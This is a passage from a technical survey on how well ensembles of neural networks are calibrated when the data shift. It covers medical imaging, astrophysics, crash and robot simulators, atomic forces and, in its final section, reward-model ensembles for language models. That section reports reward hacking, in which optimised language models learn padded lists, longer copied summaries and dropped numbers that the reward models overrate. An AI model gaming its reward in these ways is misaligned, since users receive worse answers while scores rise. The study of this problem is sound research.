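Calibration keeps an overconfident model from determining the ensemble's answer whenever the models disagree. Suppose there are two classes, and the standard model gives the wrong one 99% while the robust model gives the right one 80%. The right class then averages only 40.5%, so the ensemble is wrong. If calibration lowers the standard model's 99% to 70%, the right class averages 55% and the ensemble is correct. Equal weights after calibration also worked better than weights tuned on familiar data.

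Kumar and colleagues analyze a simplified version that adds the models' raw scores. They prove that no other way of combining the two models' outputs gives a lower error rate on familiar data if the classes are equally common, both models are calibrated, and the outputs are independent of each other given the true class.

If the spurious clue disappears in the shifted data, the standard model no longer favours any class and the ensemble follows the robust model. If the clue reverses and points to the wrong class, the standard model pulls the ensemble towards wrong answers, and the ensemble's accuracy lies between those of its members. Kumar and colleagues confirmed this on three datasets whose makers had deliberately reversed such clues.

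Averaging changes the confidence even when the clue only disappears and the answers stay right. If the robust model gives the right class 80% and the standard model gives both classes 50%, the ensemble gives the right class 65%. This is an improvement if the robust model is right only 65% of the time on such inputs, but it leaves the ensemble underconfident by 15 points if the robust model is still right 80% of the time. Users need labelled examples to tell which case applies. Kumar and colleagues note that both models usually remain very miscalibrated on shifted data after calibration on familiar data, so the gain in accuracy doesn't show that the ensemble's confidence is right.

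### Six brain-tumour classifiers on outside images

*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (Asare, 2026) reports exact calibration errors for an ensemble on new medical data. Asare fine-tuned six networks of different designs to sort brain scans into three kinds of tumour and "no tumour". He gave each network its own temperature before averaging, the order that worked better under shift for Roschewitz and colleagues.

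The outside data came from a collection that its publishers attribute to a hospital in Bangladesh. Asare found that 72% of its images were near-duplicates of images in the original data. He removed these, which left 1,675 outside images. If he had kept them, the networks would probably have looked better calibrated than they were. In the original test set, 36% of the images also had a near-duplicate among the training images.

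The table compares the original test images with the outside ones. Asare fitted the weights for the weighted average on *validation data*, which he had held out from the original training images.

| | Accuracy, original test images | Accuracy, outside images | ECE, outside images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the six networks | 95.1% | 89.6% | 8.2 points |
| Best network on outside images | 95.3% | 95.0% | 3.1 points |
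| Worst network on outside images | 95.4% | 77.6% | 20.5 points |
| Simple average of all six | 95.4% | 95.0% | 4.3 points |
| Weighted average | 95.5% | 78.3% | 14.5 points |

The simple average had about half the ECE of a typical member, but it was less well calibrated than the best member. The average's ECE had more than doubled from 1.9 points on the original test images.

Some of the remaining calibration error was underconfidence. The members' average overconfidence can't have been higher than their mean ECE of 8.2 points. The ensemble was 5.4 points more accurate than its average member and no more confident, so its overall overconfidence was at most 2.8 points. Its ECE was 4.3 points, more than that, so it must have been underconfident on some groups of images. Lowering its confidence on every image would have increased the calibration error on those groups.

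A developer could not have identified the best network in advance, because it had tied for the lowest accuracy on the validation data. MedSigLIP had the highest validation accuracy but did worst on the outside images. It is a foundation model trained on medical images and text, so broad training does not guarantee good calibration either. Asare suspects that the model's features reflect where an image came from as well as what it shows.

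Fitting the ensemble's weights on the validation data gave MedSigLIP 71% of the total weight and gave none to the network that later performed best. The weighted average therefore failed when MedSigLIP did. Wu and Gales had greatly improved an ensemble by fitting its weights, but they worked with familiar photographs, and their weaker networks were also weak on the test images. Equal weights are safer when the networks may rank differently in the new place.

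The simple average succeeded because the networks failed differently on the outside images. Two of them lost much of their accuracy, and the other four could usually outvote them. On the original test images they made largely the same mistakes. All six misclassified the same 52 of the 1,600 images, which made up between 59% and 73% of each network's errors. Averaging can rarely correct such mistakes, and the simple average was no more accurate than the best single network. (Some of the 52 may have wrong labels. Asare found ten pairs of near-identical images with different labels, and all six networks were least accurate on images from a source whose labels others had already questioned.)

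Temperatures fitted to familiar data may also suit harder images poorly. The networks were 98% to 99% accurate but underconfident on the validation data, so every fitted temperature raised confidence. On the harder original test images, these temperatures lowered the ECE of all six networks but slightly worsened their Brier scores. Asare attributes the worse scores to temperatures that raised confidence too far for these images.

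His results come from one training run per network and one outside collection of uncertain origin. They show that an equal-weight ensemble can do well when most of its members do. If four of the six networks had made the same errors on the outside images, the average would probably have made them too.

### Ensembles from cross-validation

Medical researchers often get an ensemble as a by-product of *cross-validation*. They divide the data into five parts and train five networks, holding out a different part for testing each time. nnU-Net, a widely used program for *segmentation* (marking which parts of an image belong to which organ), does this by default and averages the five networks' predictions.

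In a deep ensemble, by contrast, every member trains on all the data. Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 segmentation studies in *Lost in the Folds* and found that researchers often confuse the two. Of the ten studies that claimed to use deep ensembles, seven had used cross-validation.

To see whether the difference matters, they trained five networks in each way on three collections of medical images. The shifted data were pelvic scans of four patients from another site, abdominal scans of 23 patients with cysts that change the outline of an organ, and 95 photographs from another eye centre. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

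| | Cross-validation, familiar data | Deep ensemble, familiar data | Advantage of deep ensemble, shifted data (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelvic MRI scans | 19.3 | 16.7 | 2.5 (−0.6 to 6.0) |
| Abdominal CT scans | 19.6 | 18.3 | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.2) |
| Eye photographs | 19.9 | 17.9 | 0.8 (−0.4 to 2.0) |

On familiar data, the deep ensembles were better calibrated in all three collections, though large calibration gaps remained. Under shift, they still had an estimated advantage, but it was clearly different from zero only for abdominal scans. On another measure, which focuses on organ boundaries, their advantage under shift was 0.4 to 1.6 points, and all three intervals excluded zero.

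Kirscher and colleagues conclude that neither deep ensembles nor cross-validation ensembles are consistently more robust to shift, which is fair for all their measures taken together. For example, disagreement was slightly better at identifying badly segmented images with deep ensembles on familiar data, but on the shifted eye photographs the estimate was better for cross-validation, with a wide interval.

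The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving all members the same data, because members of the deep ensembles also had a quarter more data than members of the cross-validation ensembles. It didn't include a single network, so it doesn't show how much either kind of ensemble improves calibration.

When a condition is rare, disagreement in a cross-validation ensemble means something different from disagreement in a deep ensemble. Suppose a collection includes three patients with an unusual cyst, and all three fall into the same fifth of the data. With cross-validation, one network never trains on such a cyst and may disagree with the other four about it. That disagreement shows how a network behaves when the condition is missing from its training data. In a deep ensemble, all five networks train on the three patients, so they may agree. If no patient in the collection has such a cyst,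 this difference between the ensembles disappears.

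## Ensembles in science and engineering models

Scientists and engineers often train neural networks to stand in for slow calculations, such as car crash simulations. They can run the slow calculation on some new cases and treat its results as the true values, so they can check directly whether the members of an ensemble share an error. Most of these networks predict quantities, so the usual test is interval coverage.

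### Brown dwarfs and uncertain absorption tables

Brown dwarfs have masses between those of planets and stars. Astronomers infer the composition of their atmospheres from their spectra, using tables of how strongly each gas absorbs light at each wavelength. These tables disagree, and an estimate based on only one set omits that source of uncertainty. *Amortized Opacity Marginalization Improves C/O Interval Calibration for Brown-Dwarf Retrievals* (Heraty, 2026) tested whether an ensemble makes up for this omission.

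Heraty trained networks on simulated spectra to estimate the carbon-to-oxygen ratio. For one group of networks, the simulator always used the same absorption tables. For the other, it switched between tables for water and methane and distorted the absorption of every major gas, with new random distortions for each spectrum. Each network outputs a probability distribution for the ratio, and an ensemble pools the distributions of three networks. The table gives the share of 90% intervals that contained the true ratio.

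| Absorption in training | Absorption in testing | Single network | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | 62% | 93.2% |
| Fixed | Varied | 43.3% | 61.4% |
| Varied | Varied | 82.4% | 89.4% |

On spectra like those in the training data, a single network was badly overconfident, and pooling three networks removed the overconfidence. When the absorption varied, pooling raised interval coverage by 18 points but left it 29 points below the target. On these spectra, the ensemble's typical interval spanned 8% of the range of possible ratios, compared with 17% for the ensemble trained on varied absorption. The two ensembles had the same design and amount of training, so the difference comes from their training data.

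The size of the failure depends on how strongly Heraty distorted the absorption, and Heraty deliberately distorted it by more than the measured differences between tables. With distortions less than half as strong, the intervals of a single network trained on fixed absorption still contained the true ratio only 55% of the time. Interval coverage for the ensemble trained on varied absorption fell to 75% when the distortions were about twice as strong as in its training data.

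The kind of variation used in training also mattered. A network trained only with switched tables reached 45.4% on the varied spectra, hardly better than one trained with fixed absorption, while a network trained only with random distortions reached 79.3%. The few alternative tables did not provide enough variety to prepare the network for the other variations.

Heraty also used 2,048 labelled spectra with varied absorption to recalibrate the ensemble trained on fixed absorption. Developers whose training data miss a condition wouldn't have such spectra. Even with these spectra, interval coverage rose only to 83.0%, and the intervals were wider than those of the ensemble trained on varied absorption. This recalibration applies the same adjustment to every spectrum, but the error from a wrong absorption table differs between spectra.

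Training on one missing condition didn't protect the better ensemble against others. Telescope data contain unusable pixels, which astronomers fill in with a typical value. When Heraty filled in pixels of the simulated spectra the same way, using bad-pixel patterns from 14 real spectra, interval coverage fell from 89.4% to 68.3%. An earlier version of the paper used patterns that typically left less than half the pixels usable, and reported a fall to 47.9%. Retraining on spectra with bad pixels raised coverage to 92.8%, although Heraty drew on the same telescope data for training and testing.

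In another test, Heraty changed the width of the absorption lines in a way that no network had trained on. Interval coverage for the carbon-to-oxygen ratio barely changed, going from 91.0% to 90.1%, but coverage for the temperature at one level of the atmosphere fell from 88.5% to 61.3%. An ensemble can therefore be well calibrated for one quantity and badly overconfident for another in the same new condition.

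### More data of the same kind

When Heraty increased the training set with fixed absorption from 800 to 3,000 batches of about 128 spectra, the network became more overconfident, and its interval coverage on the varied spectra fell from 57% to 47%. The extra spectra made the network more certain about the ratio but couldn't reduce the error caused by the absorption tables, because they all relied on the same tables. This compares only two training-set sizes, so it doesn't show that more data usually makes overconfidence worse.

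More data helps when there are too few examples from the right conditions. Furlong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*, studied the rate of heating at which boiling water suddenly stops cooling a surface well. This rate, called critical heat flux, matters for the safety of nuclear reactors, and engineers have long estimated it with formulas fitted to experiments. Furlong and colleagues kept such a formula, trained networks to predict only its error, and added the predicted error to the formula's result.

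In tests with plentiful and limited training data, these hybrid models were more accurate than networks that had no formula to rely on, and they coped better with limited data. An ensemble of hybrid networks had the best overall results. Its average error was 1.8% with the better formula, compared with 6.9% for that formula alone. Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution for each weight, had slightly larger errors but better calibration.

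Furlong and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with only nine training measurements. A network without a formula had an average error of 48%, while the hybrids stayed below 6.4%. Nine measurements leave large gaps in the training data, which the formula fills with knowledge from older experiments.

These tests don't show how the hybrids would perform in conditions missing from the training data. Furlong and colleagues kept only measurements within the ranges where both of their formulas are valid, such as pressures between 0.27 and 14 megapascals. The limited training sets are therefore smaller, but their measurements come from the same ranges as the test set. A pressure of 16 megapascals would be a missing condition, and more measurements below 14 would not supply it. It is also outside the range in which both formulas are known to work, so the physics might not help there either.

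### Ensembles that are overconfident on familiar cases

The brown-dwarf ensemble was well calibrated on familiar spectra, so the missing variation explains its later failure. Other ensembles are already overconfident on data much like their training data. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, Chavare (2026) found this with simulated crashes of a two-part steel bumper into a barrier. The 90 bumper designs differ only in the thicknesses of the two parts.

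Chavare trained ten networks on 85 of the designs and tested them on the other five. The networks predicted how far one point on the front of the bumper moves over 101 time steps. Chavare used an interval of two standard deviations of the ten predictions on either side of their average. This interval should contain the simulated value about 95% of the time, but on average it did so at 42.2% of the time steps.

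| Test design | Interval coverage | Average width of interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5% | 2.4 mm |
| 37 | 6% | 3.7 mm |
| 83 | 65% | 10.0 mm |
| 5 | 67% | 11.1 mm |
| 33 | 67% | 11.1 mm |

In designs 16 and 37, the networks all predicted almost the same path, but it differed from the simulated one. As the theory of averaging predicts, their agreement did not reveal their shared error. The intervals for the other designs were wider partly because one of the ten networks happened to train badly and made stray predictions. Its average error was 6.7%, compared with about 2.5% for the rest. Removing this network would have made the average prediction more accurate but probably lowered interval coverage further.

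Missing training conditions probably don't explain the poor interval coverage, since the test designs come from the same plan as the training designs. Three test designs have a thickness outside the range that Chavare states for all 90 designs, so either the range or these thicknesses must be wrong. But the two test designs within the range had the worst coverage. A simpler explanation is that the intervals include only the spread of the networks' predictions. Kompa and colleagues found that intervals of this kind were narrow even on familiar data.

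Chavare compared the ensemble with a single network that used dropout and learned its dropout rate. The single network's intervals contained the simulated value at every time step, but they averaged 13.8 mm wide, compared with 7.7 mm for the ensemble. Its average error was also higher, at 4.5% compared with 2.9%. Chavare calls the dropout intervals well calibrated. They may be too wide, because they should miss 5% of the time and never did, but five designs are too few to tell.

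A study of robot simulators more clearly separates a general fault from the effect of new data. The Robotic World Model is a network that predicts how a four-legged robot will move, so engineers can train the robot's controller without a physical robot. A later version is an ensemble of five members and penalises the controller for actions on which they disagree. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested the published version and rebuilt ensembles on ten recordings of one robot walking.

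When prediction errors are normally distributed and the spread is right, the average error is 0.80 times the spread. For the rebuilt ensembles, it was 3.8 times the spread on the first predicted step of recordings held out from training. Singh found that the ratio on recordings used for training was 0.92 times as large as on the held-out recordings, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 1.1, so there was no clear difference. The spread was too small from the first step on both sets of recordings.

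After 100 steps, however, the ratio on the training recordings was only 0.65 times the ratio on the held-out recordings, so part of the long-range overconfidence depends on whether the ensemble was trained on the recording. But a new recording of the same robot walking on the same flat ground is a mild change compared with ice or a damaged leg.

Two features of the published model help explain its small spread. The members share about 89% of their weights, so they can't differ much. The program also feeds their average prediction back to all of them at each step, which stops their differences from building up. After 100 steps, only 4.6% of true values lay within one standard deviation of the prediction, where 68% should. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the share rose to 33%. Fully independent members also did better than members with shared weights, but their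 spread was still too small.

Developers can use ordinary held-out data to find a general fault, but not a missing condition. They can then correct the general fault by widening the intervals or making the members more independent.

### Forces between atoms

Chemists had encountered both problems earlier. To simulate how atoms move, they need the force on each atom at every moment, which neural networks can estimate much faster than quantum-mechanical calculations can. In *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, Kahle and Zipoli (2022) trained ensembles of eight networks and tested them on data outside the range of the training set.

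Their simplest system has two atoms, and the networks predict its energy from the distance between them. With ten training points over a short range of distances, all eight networks were accurate within that range. Outside it, their errors were much alike. Whether they all overestimated or all underestimated the energy at long distances depended on the *activation function*, the simple curve that each unit of the network applies to its input.

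When Kahle and Zipoli gave each unit a randomly chosen activation function, the ensemble members disagreed more at long distances, as they should, but still shared a bias at short distances. Drawing the networks from a Bayesian posterior gave more appropriate uncertainty at both short and long distances, but they tried this only on the two atoms because it takes so much computing.

For three larger systems, they compared the force errors with the spread of the eight predictions. If the errors are normally distributed and the spread is right, 90% of the errors should be smaller than 1.64 times the spread. The last column gives the multiple that was needed to cover 90% of the errors.

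| System | Training data | Test data | Multiple of the spread that covers 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium surface | 300 to 1,000 kelvin | 300, 1,000 and 1,500 kelvin | 14 |
| Liquid water | Quarter of arrangements with the lowest energy | Arrangements with higher energy | 7.7 |
| Benzene molecule | Sixth of arrangements with the lowest energy | Arrangements with higher energy | 1.4 |

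The ensembles for aluminium and water were severely overconfident, while the one for benzene had about the right spread even though its test data lay outside the range of energies in its training data. The benzene networks also had a different design, so the experiment doesn't show whether the design or the molecule made the difference. For aluminium, errors were generally about ten times the ensemble's spread at the test temperatures, some of which were in the training data, so the absence of 1,500 kelvin from that data can't explain all of the overconfidence.

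Chemists also use disagreement within an ensemble to decide which arrangements of atoms to calculate exactly and add to the training set. For aluminium, choosing the arrangements with the most disagreement was barely better than choosing at random. For water, this method found more of the large errors than random choice did, although the spread was still far too small. Kahle and Zipoli advise chemists to calibrate the spread separately for each system and network design. Calibration can avoid unnecessary calculations, but a scaling factor fitted to benzene would fail badly on aluminium.

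### Correcting a prediction with similar molecules

In *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction*, Gruich, Yao and colleagues (2026) propose an alternative to ensembles, which need several networks for each prediction. Their method uses a single network to predict a property of a molecule, such as its solubility, and the uncertainty of that prediction. It then looks up similar molecules in the training set and moves the prediction towards their measured values.

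In the simplest version, suppose that the network's uncertainty has variance $P$ and that a similar molecule's measured value counts as an observation with variance $R$. The prediction moves a fraction $P/(P+R)$ of the way to that value, and the variance falls to

$$P_{\text{new}} = \frac{P\,R}{P+R}.$$

If $P$ and $R$ are both 1, the prediction moves halfway to the measured value and the variance halves. The variance halves however far the measured value is from the prediction, unless the method discards the value for being too far away. The measured values therefore have little influence on the stated uncertainty, as with the disagreement of very wide networks.

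The less similar the molecules are, the larger $R$ becomes. The method therefore leaves the prediction and uncertainty almost unchanged for a molecule unlike any in the training set, so it helps little when the training data miss a condition. Gruich and colleagues report that the correction failed on a small dataset of 642 molecules, where the test molecules had too few similar ones in the training set.

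Their best version also learns which similarities matter for the property in question. Compared with the same network without the correction, it reduced errors on 14 of 16 datasets, by a median of 19.4%, and improved calibration. Gruich and colleagues also compare their method with ensembles of five networks, but independent tests would give developers a better basis for preferring it than its inventors' own comparison. At least ten of the datasets split training and test molecules at random, so they mostly test familiar conditions.

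### Why measures of calibration disagree

A model that predicts a quantity can be underconfident by one measure and overconfident by another. Suppose a model predicts the distance to the car ahead. Its errors are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 metre in clear weather and 3 metres in fog, and half of the images are foggy. The model always outputs a standard deviation of 2.24 metres.

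The average squared error is $(1^2 + 3^2)/2 = 5$, and the stated variance is $2.24^2 \approx 5$. A measure that compares the two shows perfect calibration, but interval coverage does not.

| Intended interval coverage | Clear weather | Fog | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 38% | 63% |
| 90% | 100% | 78% | 89% |
| 99% | 100% | 95% | 97% |

Over all images, the model is underconfident at the 50% level, nearly right at the 90% level and overconfident at the 99% level. Scaling every interval by the same factor can't correct this, because the errors mix many small ones with some large ones. The 90% intervals are also nearly right only on average, and in fog their coverage is 12 points too low.

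Singh's robot data show the same difficulty. On the first step, the published ensemble's spread would have to be 6.6 times larger for 68% of true values to lie within one standard deviation. It would have to be about 10 times larger to match the average absolute error and about 13 times larger to match the average squared error, which gives more weight to large errors. When Singh fitted a separate scaling factor for each number of steps, intervals of one standard deviation contained about the right share of true values. But after 100 steps, intervals of two standard deviations still contained only 84% of true values, compared with a target of 95%.

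Pooling different cases can also make calibration look better than it is. On recordings held out from the rebuilt ensembles, Singh's rescaled intervals contained 67% of true values after 100 steps, almost exactly the target, but only 72 of the 180 separate checks came close enough to the target. In the brown-dwarf study, recalibrating a single network raised average interval coverage over 15 quantities to 86.9%, but coverage for the carbon-to-oxygen ratio was only 70.5%. About five of the quantities barely affect the spectra, so the network gives them intervals spanning nearly the full range of possible values, and these intervals contain the true value about as often as they should.

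Prediction intervals can have the right coverage for a single quantity even when the whole distribution is wrong. Heraty's better ensemble reached 89.4% coverage for the carbon-to-oxygen ratio but tended to overestimate it, so the true value lay in the lower half of the predicted distribution too often. A check of the entire distribution revealed this bias, which wasn't visible from the interval coverage.

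Some summaries don't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Gruich and colleagues average the size of the gap between intended and actual interval coverage over levels from 10% to 90%. In the distance example, this would give one positive number that mostly reflects underconfidence and would miss the overconfidence at the 99% level. Where labelled data are available, plotting coverage at every level separately for each condition avoids these problems.

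### How often ensembles fail

These studies show that an ensemble can be severely overconfident, but not how often this happens. Heraty tested 2,048 spectra, which gives a precise figure, but only for one simulated setting and one kind of network. The 101 time steps in each of Chavare's crashes are closely related, so the average of 42.2% comes from only five designs.

A small sample is consistent with a wide range of overconfidence rates, even when every case agrees. If ensembles were overconfident in only 55% of applications, five applications chosen at random would still all show overconfidence about 5% of the time. Singh points out a similar limit for comparisons on four stretches of robot data. If two methods were equally good, the probability that one of them would win on all four by chance is 1 in 8.

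These applications are not a random sample, because researchers are more likely to study a system whose uncertainty they already distrust, and a surprising failure is easier to publish than an ensemble that works as expected. The results also vary too much for a simple count of failures. The benzene ensemble had about the right spread outside its training data, and the El Niño ensembles were underconfident in a familiar climate. To estimate how often ensembles fail, researchers would have to choose many applications before knowing the results, leave a known condition out of the training data for each, and measure interval coverage under that condition in the same way across all of them.

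## Ensembles of reward models for language models

Developers of image classifiers usually run into conditions missing from their training data by accident, whereas developers of language models create such conditions when they train a model to give answers that people like. They first collect comparisons, in which people choose the better of two answers to the same request, and use these to train a *reward model*, which scores any answer. They then train the language model to give answers that score highly.

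A reward model can be well or badly calibrated, because the difference between two scores corresponds to a probability. If $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ are the scores of two answers, the usual formula is

$$P(\text{a person prefers } a \text{ to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}.$$

A lead of 2 points means a probability of 88%.

The simplest way to optimise is *best-of-n*: the language model writes $n$ answers and a program returns the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement learning* changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. As training continues, the answers become less like the ones people compared, so developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model.

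Optimisation favours answers that the reward model scores too highly, whereas fog doesn't select the signs that a classifier gets wrong. Suppose a language model writes 64 equally good answers, and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. Researchers use the terms *overoptimisation* and *reward hacking* for cases where the scores keep rising but the answers stop improving or get worse.

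### Rules for combining the scores

An ensemble of reward models produces several scores for each answer. The obvious way to combine them is the mean. A more cautious rule takes the minimum, so that an answer needs a high score from every member. A third rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the mean,

$$R(a) = \bar r(a) - \lambda \operatorname{Var}_m\bigl(r_m(a)\bigr),$$

where $r_m(a)$ is the score from member $m$, $\bar r(a)$ is the mean, and developers choose $\lambda$. Some subtract the standard deviation instead of the variance.

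Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive these rules from a single formula. For an ensemble of $M$ members it is

$$\tilde r(a) = -\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} e^{-r_m(a)/\beta}\right).$$

For very large $\beta$ this gives the mean, and for very small $\beta$ the minimum. When $\beta$ is large but finite, the result is close to the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. It is never below the lowest score, so it is still too high for an answer that every member overrates.

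In an invented example, three members score three answers to the same request. The true quality is on the same scale as the scores.

| Answer | True quality | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6 | 5.5, 6, 6.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Off-topic reply | 2 | 10, 5, 6 | 7 | 5 | 4.8 |
| Padded list | 3 | 7.5, 8, 8.5 | 8 | 7.5 | 7.6 |

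Between the direct answer and the off-topic reply, the mean selects the off-topic reply because of one very high score, while the two cautious rules select the direct answer. All three rules select the padded list when it is available. Every member scores it 2 points above the direct answer, and the members disagree equally about both, so even a much larger penalty for disagreement would not change the order. The ensemble's predicted probability that a person prefers the list to the direct answer is 88%, while the true qualities imply 5%.

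Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that nobody can detect such an error from the scores alone. If the true quality of the list were 8, the members could have produced the same scores without any shared error.

### Members that share their pretraining

A reward model usually starts as a language model *pretrained* on a large collection of text. *Fine-tuning* on the comparisons then teaches it to score answers. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) built ensembles of five members that started from the same pretrained model and used the same comparisons. The members differed only in the random starting weights of the final scoring layer and in the order of the training data.

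Coste and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters instead of human annotators, so that every answer would have a true score. The gold model compared pairs of answers to 46,000 requests, and they trained much smaller reward models, most often with 44 million parameters, on the results. In some experiments they also reversed a quarter of the comparisons, because human annotators disagree at about that rate.

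Best-of-n sampling chose from up to 12,500 answers per request. With ensembles, the final gold score was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and up to about 75% higher when some of the comparisons were reversed. With reversed comparisons, optimising the ensemble's mean score still led to overoptimisation, but optimising its minimum or penalised mean did not.

Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model eliminated it. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times larger, which made the final answers much worse.

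Coste and colleagues also found that when they optimised for the mean, the variance between members grew to 2.5–3 times its initial value. With the disagreement penalty and reversed comparisons, it grew by only about 20%. The penalty therefore kept the language model away from answers on which the members disagreed.

### Members that differ from pretraining on

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether ensemble members share fewer errors when they are pretrained separately. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant and writing factual summaries of news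 articles. The reward models for the first two tasks learned from human comparisons.

All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but they diverged on optimised answers. Two of the largest reward models picked the same summary as the best of 64 in 43% of cases if they shared their pretraining, and in 26% if they did not.

The scores of the chosen summaries also show that reward models share errors. The reward model used to choose the summaries scored them 2.21 points higher than an average summary. This gain was 89% as large under other reward models with the same pretraining, and 76% as large under those with different pretraining. The true gain may be smaller still, because even the reward models with different pretraining were trained on the same comparisons.

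The next table shows how often the answer chosen by the largest reward models beat an ordinary answer, according to the evaluator, an even larger reward model. The language model wrote 64 candidates for each summary and 32 for each assistant answer. A single reward model reached 85.3% on summaries and 77.9% on assistant answers.

| Rule | Summaries, same pretraining | Summaries, different pretraining | Assistant, same pretraining | Assistant, different pretraining |
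|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

Giving the ensemble members different pretraining helped under every rule for combining their scores, and the choice of rule mattered less. The mean did best here, whereas Coste and colleagues had found it the riskiest rule when comparisons were noisy. The cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only on summarization with smaller reward models, where the members' individual errors may have been larger.

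Reinforcement learning moved the answers further. When Eisenstein and colleagues halved the penalty for moving away from the original model, using the smallest reward models on the assistant task, the evaluator's score fell from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model and from 1.50 to 0.04 with the mean of an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining. It fell only from 1.75 to 1.22 when the members had different pretraining. With ensembles of larger reward models that had different pretraining, the score did not fall in this way, but the evaluator had learned from the same comparisons as the ensembles. A separate language model that had not seen those comparisons found more reward hacking.

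### Mistakes that every member makes

Giving the ensemble members different pretraining did not prevent every failure. In the comparisons for the assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained lists. After reinforcement learning with such an ensemble, about half of the model's answers did. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more from the original. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer details has fewer chances to be wrong. Training with a single member as the reward model generally led to the same habits.

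Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members extrapolate in the same wrong way far from their training data. The members shared an architecture, a pretraining text collection and the human comparisons used for fine-tuning, and their pretraining runs differed only in random seed. If the comparisons contain too few long lists to show that people tire of them, another pretraining run won't supply that information.

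### Results on newer models

The reward models in both studies had at most 3 billion parameters, apart from the evaluators. *RewardUQ* (2026) tested newer ones, built on Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and measured their calibration directly. It compared dropout, a Bayesian method that learns a distribution for the weights of one scoring layer, and two kinds of ensemble. One kind had several small scoring networks on top of a frozen language model. In the other, each member also had its own small set of adjustments to the language model's layers.

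No method was consistently best. On RewardBench, a public collection of comparisons, the ECE was below 0.1 for every method at the two model sizes examined in detail. The Bayesian method's probabilities come from a single scoring layer, so these results provide no evidence that averaging several members improves calibration. Starting from a model that had already learned from 26 million comparisons affected the overall ranking more than the choice of method did, at least for methods that keep the language model frozen.

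*RewardUQ* also checked upper and lower bounds on the preference probabilities and found errors below 0.01. This measure only penalises bounds that exclude the observed frequency, so bounds of 0% and 100% would have no error. More importantly, the experiments deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so they show that reward models can be fairly well calibrated on ordinary comparisons, but not whether they stay calibrated on answers optimised to score highly with them.

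Afrin and Shihab did test optimised answers, though on a small scale. They measured how many independent reward models an ensemble is worth. If $J$ members have errors of equal size with an average correlation of $\rho$, the answer is

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}.$$

Four members were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of members would be equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. The true equivalents may be somewhat higher, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another reward model, and noise in its scores looks like an error that all members share.

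In another test, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems, and five reward models chose among them. At least one answer was correct for 44 problems. The single reward model that did best on separate data chose a correct answer for 9 problems, the ensemble mean for 12, and the minimum and the penalised mean for 13 each. These differences are too small to favour any rule. Afrin and Shihab found that the full ensemble chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than its average member did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also overstated the quality of the chosen answer by 0.11 less, on a scale where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

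Current language models also share errors when they answer questions themselves. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting didn't always select the correct answer. Developers also use language models to judge answers, and a panel of such judges could have the same weakness, though the models in this study were not reward models.

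The resources needed to train several reward models also limit the use of ensembles. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), organisations typically train only one reward model per domain. Putting several scoring layers on one language model takes fewer resources. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three such layers led to gold scores similar to those from three separate reward models. But the layers share their pretraining, and the results of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that much of the useful diversity comes from differences in pretraining.

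### Better answers without better probabilities

Most of these studies measure the quality of the optimised answers, which an ensemble can improve without improving calibration. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would leave the selected answers unchanged but raise a preference probability of 73% to 88%.

The cautious rules are not designed to produce calibrated scores. If several scores are each right on average but contain independent errors, their minimum is too low on average. Taking the minimum can still be a sensible way to avoid bad answers.

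A reward model's calibration affects what a language model learns from it. *SWE-RM* (2025) analyzes this effect for software agents, using a reward model that scores each attempt by its estimated probability of success. If attempts with a score of 0.7 succeed only half the time, each training update treats them as better than they are.

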